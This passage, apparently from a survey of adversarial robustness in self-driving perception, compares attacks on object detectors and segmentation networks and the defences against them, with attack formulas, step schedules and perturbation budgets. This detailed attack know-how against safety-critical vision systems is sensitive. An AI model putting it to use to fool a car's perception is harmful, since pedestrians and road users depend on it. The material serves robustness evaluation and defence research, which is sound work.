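Both outputs still fail when 90 percent of the signs agree, and both are correct when 60 percent do. In a narrow range between those levels, only the detector fails. If the developer fine-tunes a separate copy for each task, the two copies can also drift by different amounts. A detector that kept 90 percent of its signs would miss the pedestrian, while a segmentation network that kept 60 percent would still label her.

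Fine-tuning makes the old perturbation less effective, but it doesn't make the new backbone any safer against an attacker who obtains its weights. That attacker can recompute the perturbation and lower z by the full 1.0. Experiments that transfer attacks between models are needed to measure how much less effective the old perturbation becomes in practice.

Real backbones compute many features, and two heads may rely on different ones. If the segmentation head has its own feature, also with a value of 0.6 and weights of ±0.1, but the signs of those weights match the detector's at only 50 of the 100 pixels, the attack on the detector's feature leaves the segmentation feature unchanged. The changes to 50 pixels lower it, and the changes to the other 50 raise it by the same amount. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes a method that exploits this kind of difference to damage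 one chosen task while preserving the others.

An attacker who knows both features can still defeat both outputs. The attacker uses the 50 matching pixels to lower both features by 0.5 and splits the other 50 evenly between the features, so that the effects of those 50 cancel. Both features drop to 0.1, and the scores fall to −0.3 and −0.15. The same arithmetic applies to two separate networks, so joint failure doesn't require a shared backbone. But sharing can reduce how much the attacker has to know, because when both heads rely on the same features, an attack on the backbone alone can be enough.

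### What is provable for simple heads

For a head that consists of a single linear layer, the argument can be made exact. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that an attack cannot change a linear classifier's answer y as long as

length of the feature shift ≤ the smallest value, over all other classes j, of (score of y − score of j) / (length of W_y − W_j),

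where W_y and W_j are the weights the head uses for the two classes. A head therefore tolerates a larger shift if it separates the classes by a wide margin, and a smaller one if its weights are large. In the example above, the corresponding limits are 0.7/2 = 0.35 for the detector and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 for the segmentation network, which is why a shift of 0.38 defeated only the detector. A linear layer that labels pixels from frozen features, like the one tested with DINOv3, comes close to fitting this theorem. A detector that proposes boxes and removes duplicates doesn't.

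The theorem guarantees that if the features barely move, every linear head with a reasonable margin is safe, but it doesn't determine what happens when they move a lot. Nern and colleagues tested this with a backbone adversarially pretrained on a collection of small photographs, to which they attached linear heads for other collections. On one of these, CIFAR-10, only 13.4 percent of the images met the theorem's condition, and all of those withstood the attack. In total, 42.2 percent of the images withstood it, about three times as many as the theorem guaranteed.

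A backbone's stability also depends on the images it processes. Another of their backbones, adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, had an average feature shift under attack of 1.27 on ImageNet images and 2.75 on photographs of scenes. The linear head's accuracy under attack on the scene photographs was 85.3 percent. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, enlarged to fit, the shift was 15.7 and accuracy under attack was 16 percent. Stability measured on general photographs would therefore have to be measured again on road images.

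After all the weights were fine-tuned, the score measured beforehand no longer predicted how robust the result would be. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut accuracy under attack from 42.2 to 3.9 percent with the first backbone, but raised it from about 16 to 38.4 percent with the ImageNet one. The theorem still applies, but to the fine-tuned backbone, whose features may shift by a very different amount than the original's.

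*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) examines whether robustness can pass from pretraining to a later task. Its proof uses a simplified model in which every image is a mixture of a few hidden patterns. If adversarial pretraining produces a network in which each unit responds to only one pattern, a head trained later on ordinary images is robust too. For ordinary pretraining, the proof shows only that some network with the lowest possible loss would leave the later task vulnerable, not that developers usually end up with such a network.

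### What correlated misses cost

The misses of two functions can also coincide only part of the time. If each function misses an object with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If p is 1 percent and misses are independent, both networks miss in 0.01 percent of frames, as in the earlier cyclist example. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00505, or about 0.5 percent. At 30 frames a second, that is about 545 joint misses an hour instead of 11. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives about 118. With a correlation of 0.5, the segmentation network fails in about half of the frames where the detector fails, although its overall error rate is still 1 percent.

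These numbers don't translate directly into danger on the road. A planner that tracks objects over time can survive a miss in a single frame, but misses in consecutive frames are much worse than the same number spread over an hour. A low correlation on ordinary images also doesn't rule out joint failure under attack, because an attacker can cause both functions to fail deliberately. In the example with two features, the attacker defeated both outputs even when their features were entirely distinct.

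### Does training on more tasks help?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that a shared backbone can be an advantage, because a network trained on several tasks is harder to fool on all of them at once. If an attacker defeats one task, they say, the car can still rely on another.

Their argument starts from the gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly small changes to the pixels can increase it. With M equally weighted tasks, the overall loss is the average of the tasks' losses, so its gradient is the average of their gradients r₁, …, r_M. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Mao and colleagues derive

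vulnerability ∝ √[ (1 + (2/M) · Σ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ)) / M ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of tasks. If every pair has the same correlation c, this simplifies to √[(1 + (M − 1)c)/M]. A single task has a vulnerability of 1 on this scale. Two tasks have 0.71 if their gradients are uncorrelated, 0.87 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1 if the gradients are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of tasks couldn't bring the figure below 0.71.

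The derivation assumes that the tasks' gradients average to zero and all follow the same distribution, but there is no particular reason to expect this for detection and segmentation losses. The proof also limits the overall length of the perturbation (an *l2* limit), whereas the perturbation budget used so far limits the change to each pixel separately (an *l∞* limit).

The formula describes the average loss, and a lower average doesn't mean that any task is safe. If two tasks have uncorrelated gradients of equal length, the best joint attack raises each task's loss 71 percent as much as an attack on that task alone would. To first order, an attacker can make up the difference on both tasks with a perturbation 41 percent larger.

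Mao and colleagues also treat each pixel of a segmentation as a separate task, and they give this as the reason segmentation resists attacks better than classification. This mostly protects the average pixel. To erase one distant pedestrian, an attacker needs to change the labels of at most a thousand neighbouring pixels. In Mao and colleagues' tests, adding pixels improved robustness more slowly as the pixels became closer and more correlated.

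The measured gains in robustness were small. On Cityscapes, 100 rounds of PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced a segmentation network's mIoU from 48.6 to 10.2 percent. A network that also learned to reconstruct the image scored 11.2 percent under attack. Depth estimation gained somewhat more. Its error under attack fell from 10.8 to 9.7 when the network also learned segmentation, though the error on clean images was only 1.8. On indoor photographs, adding a second task helped in 90 of 110 combinations. For each combination, however, the researchers tried two weights for the added task and kept the one that gave the more robust network, which biases the count in favour of their claim. None of the experiments included an object detector.

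Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim that added tasks help a network resist attacks, using 935 networks trained on the same collection of indoor images. They confirmed it for attacks with an l2 limit, but added tasks didn't reliably help against attacks with a limit on each pixel or at budgets above 4/255. Larger backbones did worse. When the attack targeted one task, 80 percent of the multi-task networks built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than networks trained on that task alone.

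They propose that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. For equally weighted tasks, they prove that adding one increases the vulnerability of the set by at most

ε · (average gradient length of the new task + largest average gradient length among the old tasks).

This is only an upper limit, so it can't prove that adding a task does harm. But measured vulnerability often rose as the attack targeted more tasks, and segmentation accounted for much of the increase.

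Ghamizi and colleagues found that optimising the weights of the tasks in training made models less vulnerable to PGD, but not to stronger attacks. They measured how much an attack increased each task's error relative to its error on clean images. For segmentation trained together with depth, PGD increased the error by 86 percent with equal weights and by 52 percent with optimised ones. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, increased it by 91 and 92 percent respectively. They also built an attack that rebalances the tasks' gradients at every step, according to how far each task's loss has moved from its starting value, and it removed the advantage too.

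Imbalanced gradients may explain why the weaker attack was misleading. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows that when one part of a loss dominates the gradient, PGD can move in a poor direction and miss adversarial examples. Maximising the sum of several tasks' losses carries a similar risk, because an attack can raise the total by damaging the easiest task and leaving the others nearly intact. *Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization* criticises earlier joint attacks for ignoring such differences in difficulty. To test whether one output can back up another, an attack should focus on the task it has damaged least.

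Ghamizi and colleagues still found benefits in multi-task training. Under Auto-PGD with equal weights, four of their five tasks had at least one partner that made them less vulnerable. With segmentation as its partner, one form of depth estimation suffered a 17-fold increase in error instead of 24-fold. Segmentation gained almost nothing, as its best partner reduced the increase in error from 89 to 88 percent. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) compares methods of balancing tasks and reports that the choice affects robustness on small images of handwritten digits. However, it used a single-step attack, and the results of Ghamizi and colleagues are a good reason to test a stronger attack before relying on that finding.

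On this evidence, training on several tasks is a poor defence for a driving network. Mao and colleagues correctly identify gradient correlation as important, but their formula leaves out differences between tasks that turned out to matter.

### Uneven effects in driving networks

The two quantities that matter most for a car are how closely the detection and segmentation gradients align and how far fine-tuning moves a backbone from its public version. Both depend on training, so researchers have to measure them rather than derive them from theory. In 2023, *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, still described the effect of parameter sharing on robustness as unclear.

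Measurements on driving networks suggest that the alignment depends on which two tasks are compared. In attacks on UniNet with Cityscapes images, NavInfo found strong interactions among tasks that identify what things are and among tasks that concern geometry. The effects between the two groups were unequal and weakened towards the higher layers of the network.

Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) attacked a network whose four heads share one ResNet-18 backbone, using 100 fisheye-camera images, in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*. A white-box attack on segmentation lowered segmentation mIoU by 86.8 percent and detection mAP by 37.6 percent. An attack on the detector itself lowered detection mAP only slightly more, by 39.8 percent, and lowered segmentation mIoU by only 5.1 percent.

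The 37.6 percent loss in detection may have come from the detector's own fragility rather than from damage passed on through shared features. When Sobh and colleagues slightly blurred the images without attacking them, detection fell by 34.3 percent and segmentation by 4.4 percent, much the same imbalance as under attack. They didn't run the attacked images through a detector with its own backbone. If such a detector lost just as much accuracy, shared features would not be needed to explain the loss.

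## Attacks on detectors and segmentation networks when the attacker knows the whole model

An attacker who has a network's weights can bring the accuracy of an ordinarily trained detector or segmentation network close to zero with changes to its input too small for a person to notice. The gradients pass through the head and the backbone together, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them is weak. White-box attacks matter to the question of shared backbones mainly because researchers use them to measure robustness. A claim that one backbone makes a detector more robust than another is reliable only if it was tested with a strong attack, and several published defences scored well because they were tested with weak ones.

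### Many predictions in one image

An attacker has to change only one prediction to fool an image classifier. A segmentation network makes about two million predictions for the example photograph from Cityscapes, one per pixel. A detector returns far fewer, but it selects them from a large pool of candidates that also changes when the image changes. Removing the highest-scoring box around a pedestrian may not hide the pedestrian, because a neighbouring box that non-maximum suppression would have deleted as a duplicate can take its place.

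In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) attacked both tasks with one method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It starts from a set of *targets*, which are pixels for segmentation and proposed boxes for detection. The attacker assigns each target a wrong class by shuffling the list of classes once per image, so every "person" target in an image might be assigned "train".

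In each round, the attacker runs the network and finds the *active set*, the targets that it still classifies correctly. Only these contribute to the next change:

r = sum over active targets n of the gradient of (score of n's wrong class − score of n's true class).

The attacker scales r so that no colour value changes by more than 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, adds it to the image and runs the network again. The changes accumulate until the active set is empty or the attack reaches a limit of 200 rounds for segmentation or 150 for detection. As targets leave the active set, the remaining ones have more influence on the direction of the next change.

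Attacking a two-stage detector takes an extra step because the detector proposes new boxes for the altered image. Xie and colleagues found that it could still classify these correctly even when the attack had fooled it on all the original boxes. They therefore made the original set much denser by raising the IoU threshold for deleting duplicate proposals from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They kept those that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and for which the detector gave the object's class a confidence above 0.1. With so many boxes under attack, any new proposal is likely to lie within a few pixels of one that the detector already misclassifies, and the detector usually misclassifies the new one too.

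On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, DAG reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG backbone from 69.1 to 5.9 percent, and the mIoU of a fully convolutional segmentation network, also with a VGG backbone, from 65.5 to 4.1 percent. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, the scores were 68.7 and 65.5 percent, almost the same as without an attack. The damage came from the pattern of the changes, as in the earlier example with a hundred pixels.

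These 2017 results are for networks that researchers no longer use much, but newer designs did no better without a defence. In 2023, Li and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid, reducing its AP50 on PASCAL VOC from 80.4 to 0.1 percent with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Xie and colleagues also defeated two detectors and two segmentation networks at once by computing a separate perturbation for each network and adding the four together. The networks used three different backbone designs. On the images used for this test, the combined perturbation cut the detectors' mAP from 56.8 and 68.9 percent to 5.1 and 5.9 percent, and the segmentation networks' mIoU from 35.7 and 54.9 percent to 4.5 and 5.1 percent. Xie and colleagues attribute this to different architectures producing nearly orthogonal perturbations, which interfere little with one another.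 The result confirms in practice that networks can fail together without sharing a backbone. DAG perturbations computed for a single network also transferred to others to some extent.

### Pixels that are already wrong

For segmentation, PGD usually maximises a loss called *cross-entropy*, which for one pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. The attacker averages this loss over all pixels, but the average is a poor measure of how many pixels the network misclassifies.

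Maximizing the average loss over all pixels can favor changes that cause no new errors. Suppose the network already mislabels one pixel and gives its true class a probability of 0.01. Lowering that to 0.001 raises the pixel's loss by 2.3 without creating a new error. Another pixel is labeled correctly, with a probability of 0.9. Lowering that to 0.4 while a single other class rises to 0.6 flips the label but raises the loss by only 0.8.

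The gradients have the same bias. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, give bounds on the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a pixel's class scores. With K classes, its squared length lies between

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² and (1 − p)² + (1 − p).

Both bounds grow as p falls. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has a gradient at least ten times as long as that of a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.99. As the attack succeeds on more pixels, their gradients increasingly outweigh those of the pixels that are still correct.

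DAG avoids this by dropping the wrong pixels altogether, but then nothing holds them in place, and some become correct again as the image changes. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, keep both groups and vary their weights:

loss = (1 − λ) · (loss on correct pixels) + λ · (loss on wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T) in round t of T.

In a run of 100 rounds, misclassified pixels start with a weight of zero. By round 51 their weight is 0.25, against 0.75 for correctly classified pixels, and by the last round the two weights are almost equal. The attack therefore focuses on changing correct labels in the early rounds, and later also works to keep the changed pixels misclassified.

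SegPGD still treats each pixel as either right or wrong, so a pixel's weight jumps when its predicted label changes. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) uses a smooth weight instead, the cosine similarity between the network's class probabilities and the one-hot true label. With two classes, a pixel whose true class has probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one whose true class has probability 0.1 gets 0.11. On PASCAL VOC, PGD reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 network to 6.8 percent, SegPGD to 2.7 percent and CosPGD to almost 0 after 100 iterations.

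They also show an example in which PGD and SegPGD changed the predicted labels across most of an image to a class that was really present in one region, so the labels in that region stayed correct. Only CosPGD changed those labels too.

### Combining attacks in SEA

Croce and colleagues combined attacks with different objectives in an ensemble called SEA. One objective uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Its gradient shrinks to zero as the predicted probability of the true class approaches zero, so badly misclassified pixels gradually stop influencing the attack. Another objective masks misclassified pixels completely, much as DAG does.

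SEA's remaining objective targets mIoU. A class's IoU is at most TP / (TP + FN), the share of the class's own pixels that the network labels correctly, so lowering that share for every class lowers the upper bound on mIoU. The attack masks pixels the network already mislabels and divides the weight of each remaining pixel by its class's pixel count in the training images. If road has nine times as many pixels as pedestrians, one pedestrian pixel counts as much as nine road pixels. This attack is more relevant to driving than one on pixel accuracy.

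SEA runs Auto-PGD for 300 iterations on each objective, starting with a larger perturbation budget and reducing it in stages. For a final budget of 4/255, it runs 90 iterations at 8/255, 90 at 6/255 and 120 at 4/255. Croce and colleagues found that this usually worked better than using the final budget throughout or restarting from random points. SEA then keeps the most damaging result for each image. For mIoU, which depends on all the test images together, it instead searches for a damaging combination of results.

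They tested it on a normally trained UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional backbone. On clean PASCAL VOC images, the network had a pixel accuracy of 93.4 percent and an mIoU of 77.2 percent. The table shows its scores under attack, in percent.

| Budget | Accuracy, CosPGD | Accuracy, SegPGD | Accuracy, SEA | mIoU, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 36.9 |
| 0.5/255 | 46.9 | 43.0 | 31.1 | 8.6 |
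| 1/255 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

At 1/255, the attacker can change each colour value by one step, and 4.9 percent of pixels keep the right label. Smaller budgets are less than one step, so saving the image in an 8-bit format could erase the change, but they are still useful for measuring how sensitive the network is. At 0.25/255, accuracy is still 70 percent, but mIoU has halved.

SegPGD did better than CosPGD here, which contradicts the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and different numbers of rounds, and CosPGD's clearest advantage in its own tests came early in the attack. Neither attack seems reliably stronger, which is a good reason to run several.

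In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) let the attacker adjust which pixels the attack concentrates on. They multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q), where the attacker chooses q. Setting q to 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy. By their analysis, the attack concentrates on pixels with p around 0.5 when q is 0, and around 0.67 when q is −1. They found that no fixed q was best for every dataset, network and budget, so their attack starts with a negative q, which targets pixels the network is confident about, and raises it towards 1.

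When every attack ran for 300 iterations, TsallisPGD had the best average rank across tests on Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, ahead of SegPGD, CosPGD, and SEA's Jensen-Shannon and masked attacks, each run on its own. This suggests that robustness scores from the older attacks were still somewhat too high, including on street images. An average rank doesn't show how large the improvement is, though, and an ensemble of several attacks could still beat TsallisPGD.

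### Attacking the class or the box

A detector can fail by giving an object the wrong class or by putting the box in the wrong place, and an attacker can maximise the loss for either error alone. Li and colleagues compared these two attacks and a third that combines them and adjusts for how common each class is. All three used 20 rounds of PGD at a budget of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC. SSD is an early one-stage detector. The adversarially trained versions in the table started from ordinary pretrained backbones. Scores are AP50 in percent.

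| Detector | Clean | Attack on class | Attack on box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |

Either attack makes an undefended detector fail almost completely. Against the adversarially trained ones, attacking the class does about twice as much damage as attacking the box. This is probably partly because the score, AP50, allows quite large position errors. A box 100 pixels wide has to move about 33 pixels sideways before its IoU falls below 0.5. The stricter COCO score would penalize more of these errors, and more of them might matter when a planner has to steer the car close to a cyclist.

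Combining the two losses doesn't always make an attack stronger. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 21.8 percent under the combined attack and 19.0 percent under the attack on the classification loss alone.

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors that the attack on classification caused in three types of detector, all adversarially trained on COCO. Most were missed objects and false detections in the background, while confusion between kinds of object contributed less. A false detection could make a car brake unnecessarily.

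The three detectors lost the largest share of their accuracy on small objects, such as the distant pedestrian in the example photograph. At a budget of 4/255, their mAP fell from 41–50 percent to 22–27 percent on large objects, a relative loss of about 45 percent, and from 12–17 percent to 5–7 percent on small objects, a relative loss of about 60 percent. Li and colleagues emphasise that accuracy under attack follows accuracy on clean images. This is broadly true, but accuracy on small objects, already lower on clean images, also fell by a larger proportion.

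### Is one task harder to attack?

The measurements by Xie and colleagues don't support very well their argument that detection is harder to attack than segmentation because an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes. With VGG backbones, DAG needed 54 rounds on average for the segmentation network and 41 for the detector, and the perturbations for the detector were about half as large. With the older and smaller backbones, the detector took longer, at 47 rounds against 32 for the segmentation network.

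DAG attacked at most a few thousand proposals per image, so the number of possible boxes is also the wrong number to count. By comparison, a 500 by 375 photograph has 187,500 pixels, and tens of thousands of them often belong to objects.

According to Matyasko and colleagues, early attacks on segmentation averaged the loss over pixels, and the weak results led researchers to believe that segmentation networks were inherently more robust than classifiers. Better attacks later overturned this belief. A network can be hard to attack only because a naive search needs many iterations to find a perturbation. An attacker who can run more iterations or use a better loss does much better against such a network.

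Published scores can't establish whether detectors or segmentation networks are more vulnerable. At a budget of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, an ordinary Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 fell to an AP50 of 0.1 percent after 20 rounds of PGD. PSPNet, a segmentation network with the same type of backbone, still had an mIoU of 3.4 percent after 100 rounds in the tests by Gu and colleagues. This small difference is weak evidence that segmentation is more robust, because PGD is a poor attack on segmentation, the two scores measure different things, and both are so close to zero that they reveal little about which network failed first. Studies also differ in which pixels they attack. Xie and colleagues left background pixels alone, whereas Croce and colleagues attacked them too, arguing that no real attacker would spare them.

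A fair comparison would put a detection head and a segmentation head on the same backbone and test both on the same images. Cityscapes would be suitable because it outlines individual people and vehicles, and boxes can be derived from those outlines. For each pedestrian, researchers would find the smallest perturbation budget that stops the detector from returning a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the smallest that makes the segmentation network mislabel most of the pedestrian's pixels. Each attack would use a loss suited to its task, target only that pedestrian, and run until further iterations stopped improving it. The budgets would have to start well below 1/255, since ordinary networks have little accuracy left above that level. Comparing the two budgets for each pedestrian would also show how often detection could still back up segmentation, or the reverse.

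### Defences that passed weak tests

AARD, a defence for object detectors, uses an extra network to tell clean images from attacked ones. Its developers reported an AP50 of 41.5 percent under an attack on classification. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on the released code and weights, changing only PGD's step size, which they cut from the full budget of 8/255 to a quarter of it. AP50 fell to 0.7 percent, below the 1.3 percent of an undefended SSD.

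Li and colleagues found that AARD's extra network recognised only large perturbations and missed an attack that built up in small steps. Large steps also restrict the perturbations PGD can produce. If each step equals the whole budget of 8 and the attack starts from the clean image, a colour value can only be 8 lower, unchanged or 8 higher. AARD's AP50 of 75.4 percent on clean images was, in hindsight, a warning sign, because it was almost the same as the undefended detector's, while every other adversarially trained SSD they tested with an ordinary pretrained backbone scored about 55.

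They found a similar weakness in tests of panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. An attack from earlier work had reduced an ordinary network's panoptic quality, the usual score for this task, to 12.3 percent. Their own attack on the class reduced it to 1.5 percent.

For segmentation, the best-known case is DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training that adds branches to the network during training. Gu and colleagues tested it on Cityscapes with more rounds of PGD than its developers had used. The table gives mIoU in percent for PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone at a budget of 8/255. "PGD, 3 rounds" means adversarial training on examples from a three-round PGD attack.

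| Training | Clean | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| DDC-AT | 71.9 | 24.4 | 20.9 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 3 rounds | 71.3 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| PGD, 7 rounds | 69.9 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 rounds | 70.2 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 23.1 |

The network trained on three-round PGD ranks first in a ten-round test, but after 100 rounds it is the worst of the four adversarially trained networks by a wide margin. By then, DDC-AT has lost almost half of its ten-round score. A short test can therefore lead to the wrong choice of defence. Agnihotri and colleagues found a similar reversal between architectures, with PSPNet looking more robust than DeepLabV3 after three rounds of SegPGD but less robust after five or more.

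Even 100 rounds of PGD made DDC-AT look more robust than it is. When Croce and colleagues attacked it with SEA on PASCAL VOC at 2/255, a quarter of the budget in the table, its pixel accuracy fell from 92.8 to 0.2 percent. The two networks trained with seven-round attacks look much more robust, but their Cityscapes scores come from PGD alone, so 23 percent is best read as an upper limit. SEA relies entirely on gradients, so it could also overestimate the robustness of a defence that merely hides them.

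*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers both tasks, concludes that segmentation is still far from reliable under attack. It collects published results for supposedly robust segmentation networks. In one, ten rounds of CosPGD at 8/255 reduced an adversarially trained PSPNet from 74.8 to 17.1 percent mIoU, and SegPGD reduced it to 20.6. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports an attack that brings mIoU on PASCAL VOC below 3 percent within ten rounds, which would reduce the computation needed for adversarial training on strong examples. For detectors, the scores from Li and colleagues rest on 20 rounds of PGD, so stronger attacks may also lower the accuracy of their adversarially trained models further than the tables suggest. Croce and colleagues, however, trained segmentation networks that kept much of their accuracy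 under SEA, and the best of them started from adversarially pretrained backbones.

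## Experiments that change the backbone and keep the task fixed

In a clean backbone swap, researchers train the same detector or segmentation network twice, with the same images and settings, but start from a different pretrained backbone each time. Most published comparisons are somewhat less controlled, because researchers often also change the learning rate, the training method or the network's size.

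### A detector with an adversarially pretrained backbone

Developers of robust detectors used to start with an ordinarily pretrained backbone and use adversarial training only on the detection images. Li and colleagues suspected that this was too late, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and the PASCAL VOC training set they used has only 16,551 images, while ImageNet has more than a million. They started with a ResNet-50 that another group had adversarially trained on ImageNet classification, then trained the whole detector adversarially on VOC.

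Their recipe also trains the backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate, so its weights stay closer to their pretrained values. It replaces stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with AdamW as the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

With an ordinary backbone and the older settings, an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 19.0 percent under an attack on its class predictions at 8/255, compared with 32.2 percent with the new recipe. Its AP50 on clean images rose from 58.5 to 69.7 percent. The undefended detector scored 80.4 percent, so the new recipe recovered about half of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The older SSD detector gained less, rising from 20.7 to 25.2 percent under attack. Li and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher input resolution.

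The recipe changes three things at once, so the 13-point gain can't be attributed to the backbone alone. The researchers also varied the three separately, and the table below gives the most relevant runs. All use adversarial training on VOC, and the scores are AP50 in percent.

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Attack on class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
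| Ordinary, from a trained detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarially pretrained | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarially pretrained | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Ordinary, from a trained detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarially pretrained | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarially pretrained | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Adversarially pretrained | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

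The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of the backbone, because only the starting weights differ. Between them, the score under attack rises from 19.0 to 29.0 percent. The backbone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the headline gain, and the gentler training accounts for the rest.

With AdamW at the full learning rate, the advantage almost disappears. The detector scores 21.2 percent under attack, barely above the 20.0 of one that started from an ordinary backbone, and its clean accuracy drops too. Fast updates evidently overwrite much of what the backbone learned in pretraining. The score under attack is 30.8 percent at a hundredth of the full rate and 32.2 at a tenth, then falls quickly, to 28.5 at a fifth.

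SGD at its own full rate did far less harm, though, with a drop of only about two points. The two "full" rates aren't comparable, because each optimiser scales its updates differently. Whether fine-tuning a whole detector destroys the backbone's robustness therefore depends on how far the training moves the weights.

The frozen backbone is perhaps the most informative case. It never learned from detection images, so any resistance it contributes must come from ImageNet. The detector built on it still kept 30.0 percent, within about two points of the best result. The comparison lacks a run that freezes an ordinary backbone and trains only the head adversarially, which would have shown how much a robust head can do by itself.

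Longer adversarial training on detection images didn't make up for an ordinarily pretrained backbone. When Li and colleagues trained for ten times the usual length, robustness improved slightly, then levelled off well below that of the new recipe. Adversarial pretraining takes roughly three or four times as much computation as ordinary pretraining, but it only has to be done once, and several adversarially pretrained backbones are public.

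### Three detectors on the same backbone

If the backbone matters most, changing the head should matter less. Li and colleagues tested this on COCO at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using adversarially trained versions of three detectors that have little in common apart from the backbone: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a faster-training relative of DETR. The table gives AP50 in percent under an attack on the predicted class.

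| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 | Adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.6 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 17.7 | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 18.4 | 27.7 | 32.0 |

Changing the detector but keeping the backbone changed the score by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with the robust ConvNeXt-T raised it by about 14 points for every detector. Attacks computed on one detector transferred better to detectors with the same backbone than to those with a different one.

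The heads differ more under other attacks. When the attack combines the class and box losses, Faster R-CNN on the robust ResNet-50 keeps 29.3 percent and FCOS keeps 24.0 percent. Under an attack on the boxes alone, DN-DETR scores 43.6 percent with the ordinary backbone and 43.8 percent with the robust one, so the robust backbone made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that backbones matter more for robustness than the parts specific to detection. Their results support this well for attacks on the class, but less uniformly for attacks on the box.

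It is also hard to say why ConvNeXt-T does better than ResNet-50. The two are about the same size but differ in design, and ConvNeXt-T was already the more robust classifier. Under a strong attack it classified 48.8 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 36.4 percent for ResNet-50. It also raises Faster R-CNN's accuracy on clean images from 49.3 to 55.4 percent. Higher clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the share of it that survives the attack also rises, from 52 to 58 percent. Li and colleagues report that better adversarial pretraining of the same backbone also improves detection, which suggests that design is only part of the explanation.

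They then used the finding to redesign the detectors, adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and making the heads smaller. Faster R-CNN's head shrank from 17.7 to 7.3 million parameters. AP50 under attack rose by 0.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 1.6 for FCOS and 0.8 for DN-DETR, and clean accuracy rose by about a point for each. The gains are small, but cutting more than half of a head's parameters did no visible harm.

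Li and colleagues explain this with an intuition, supported by a preliminary experiment, that a disturbance grows as it passes through a network's layers. A robust backbone keeps the disturbance small before it reaches the head, but with a fragile backbone it is already large by then, and training the head adversarially can do little about it. This fits the earlier formula, in which every head receives the backbone's feature shift.

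### The same change in a segmentation network

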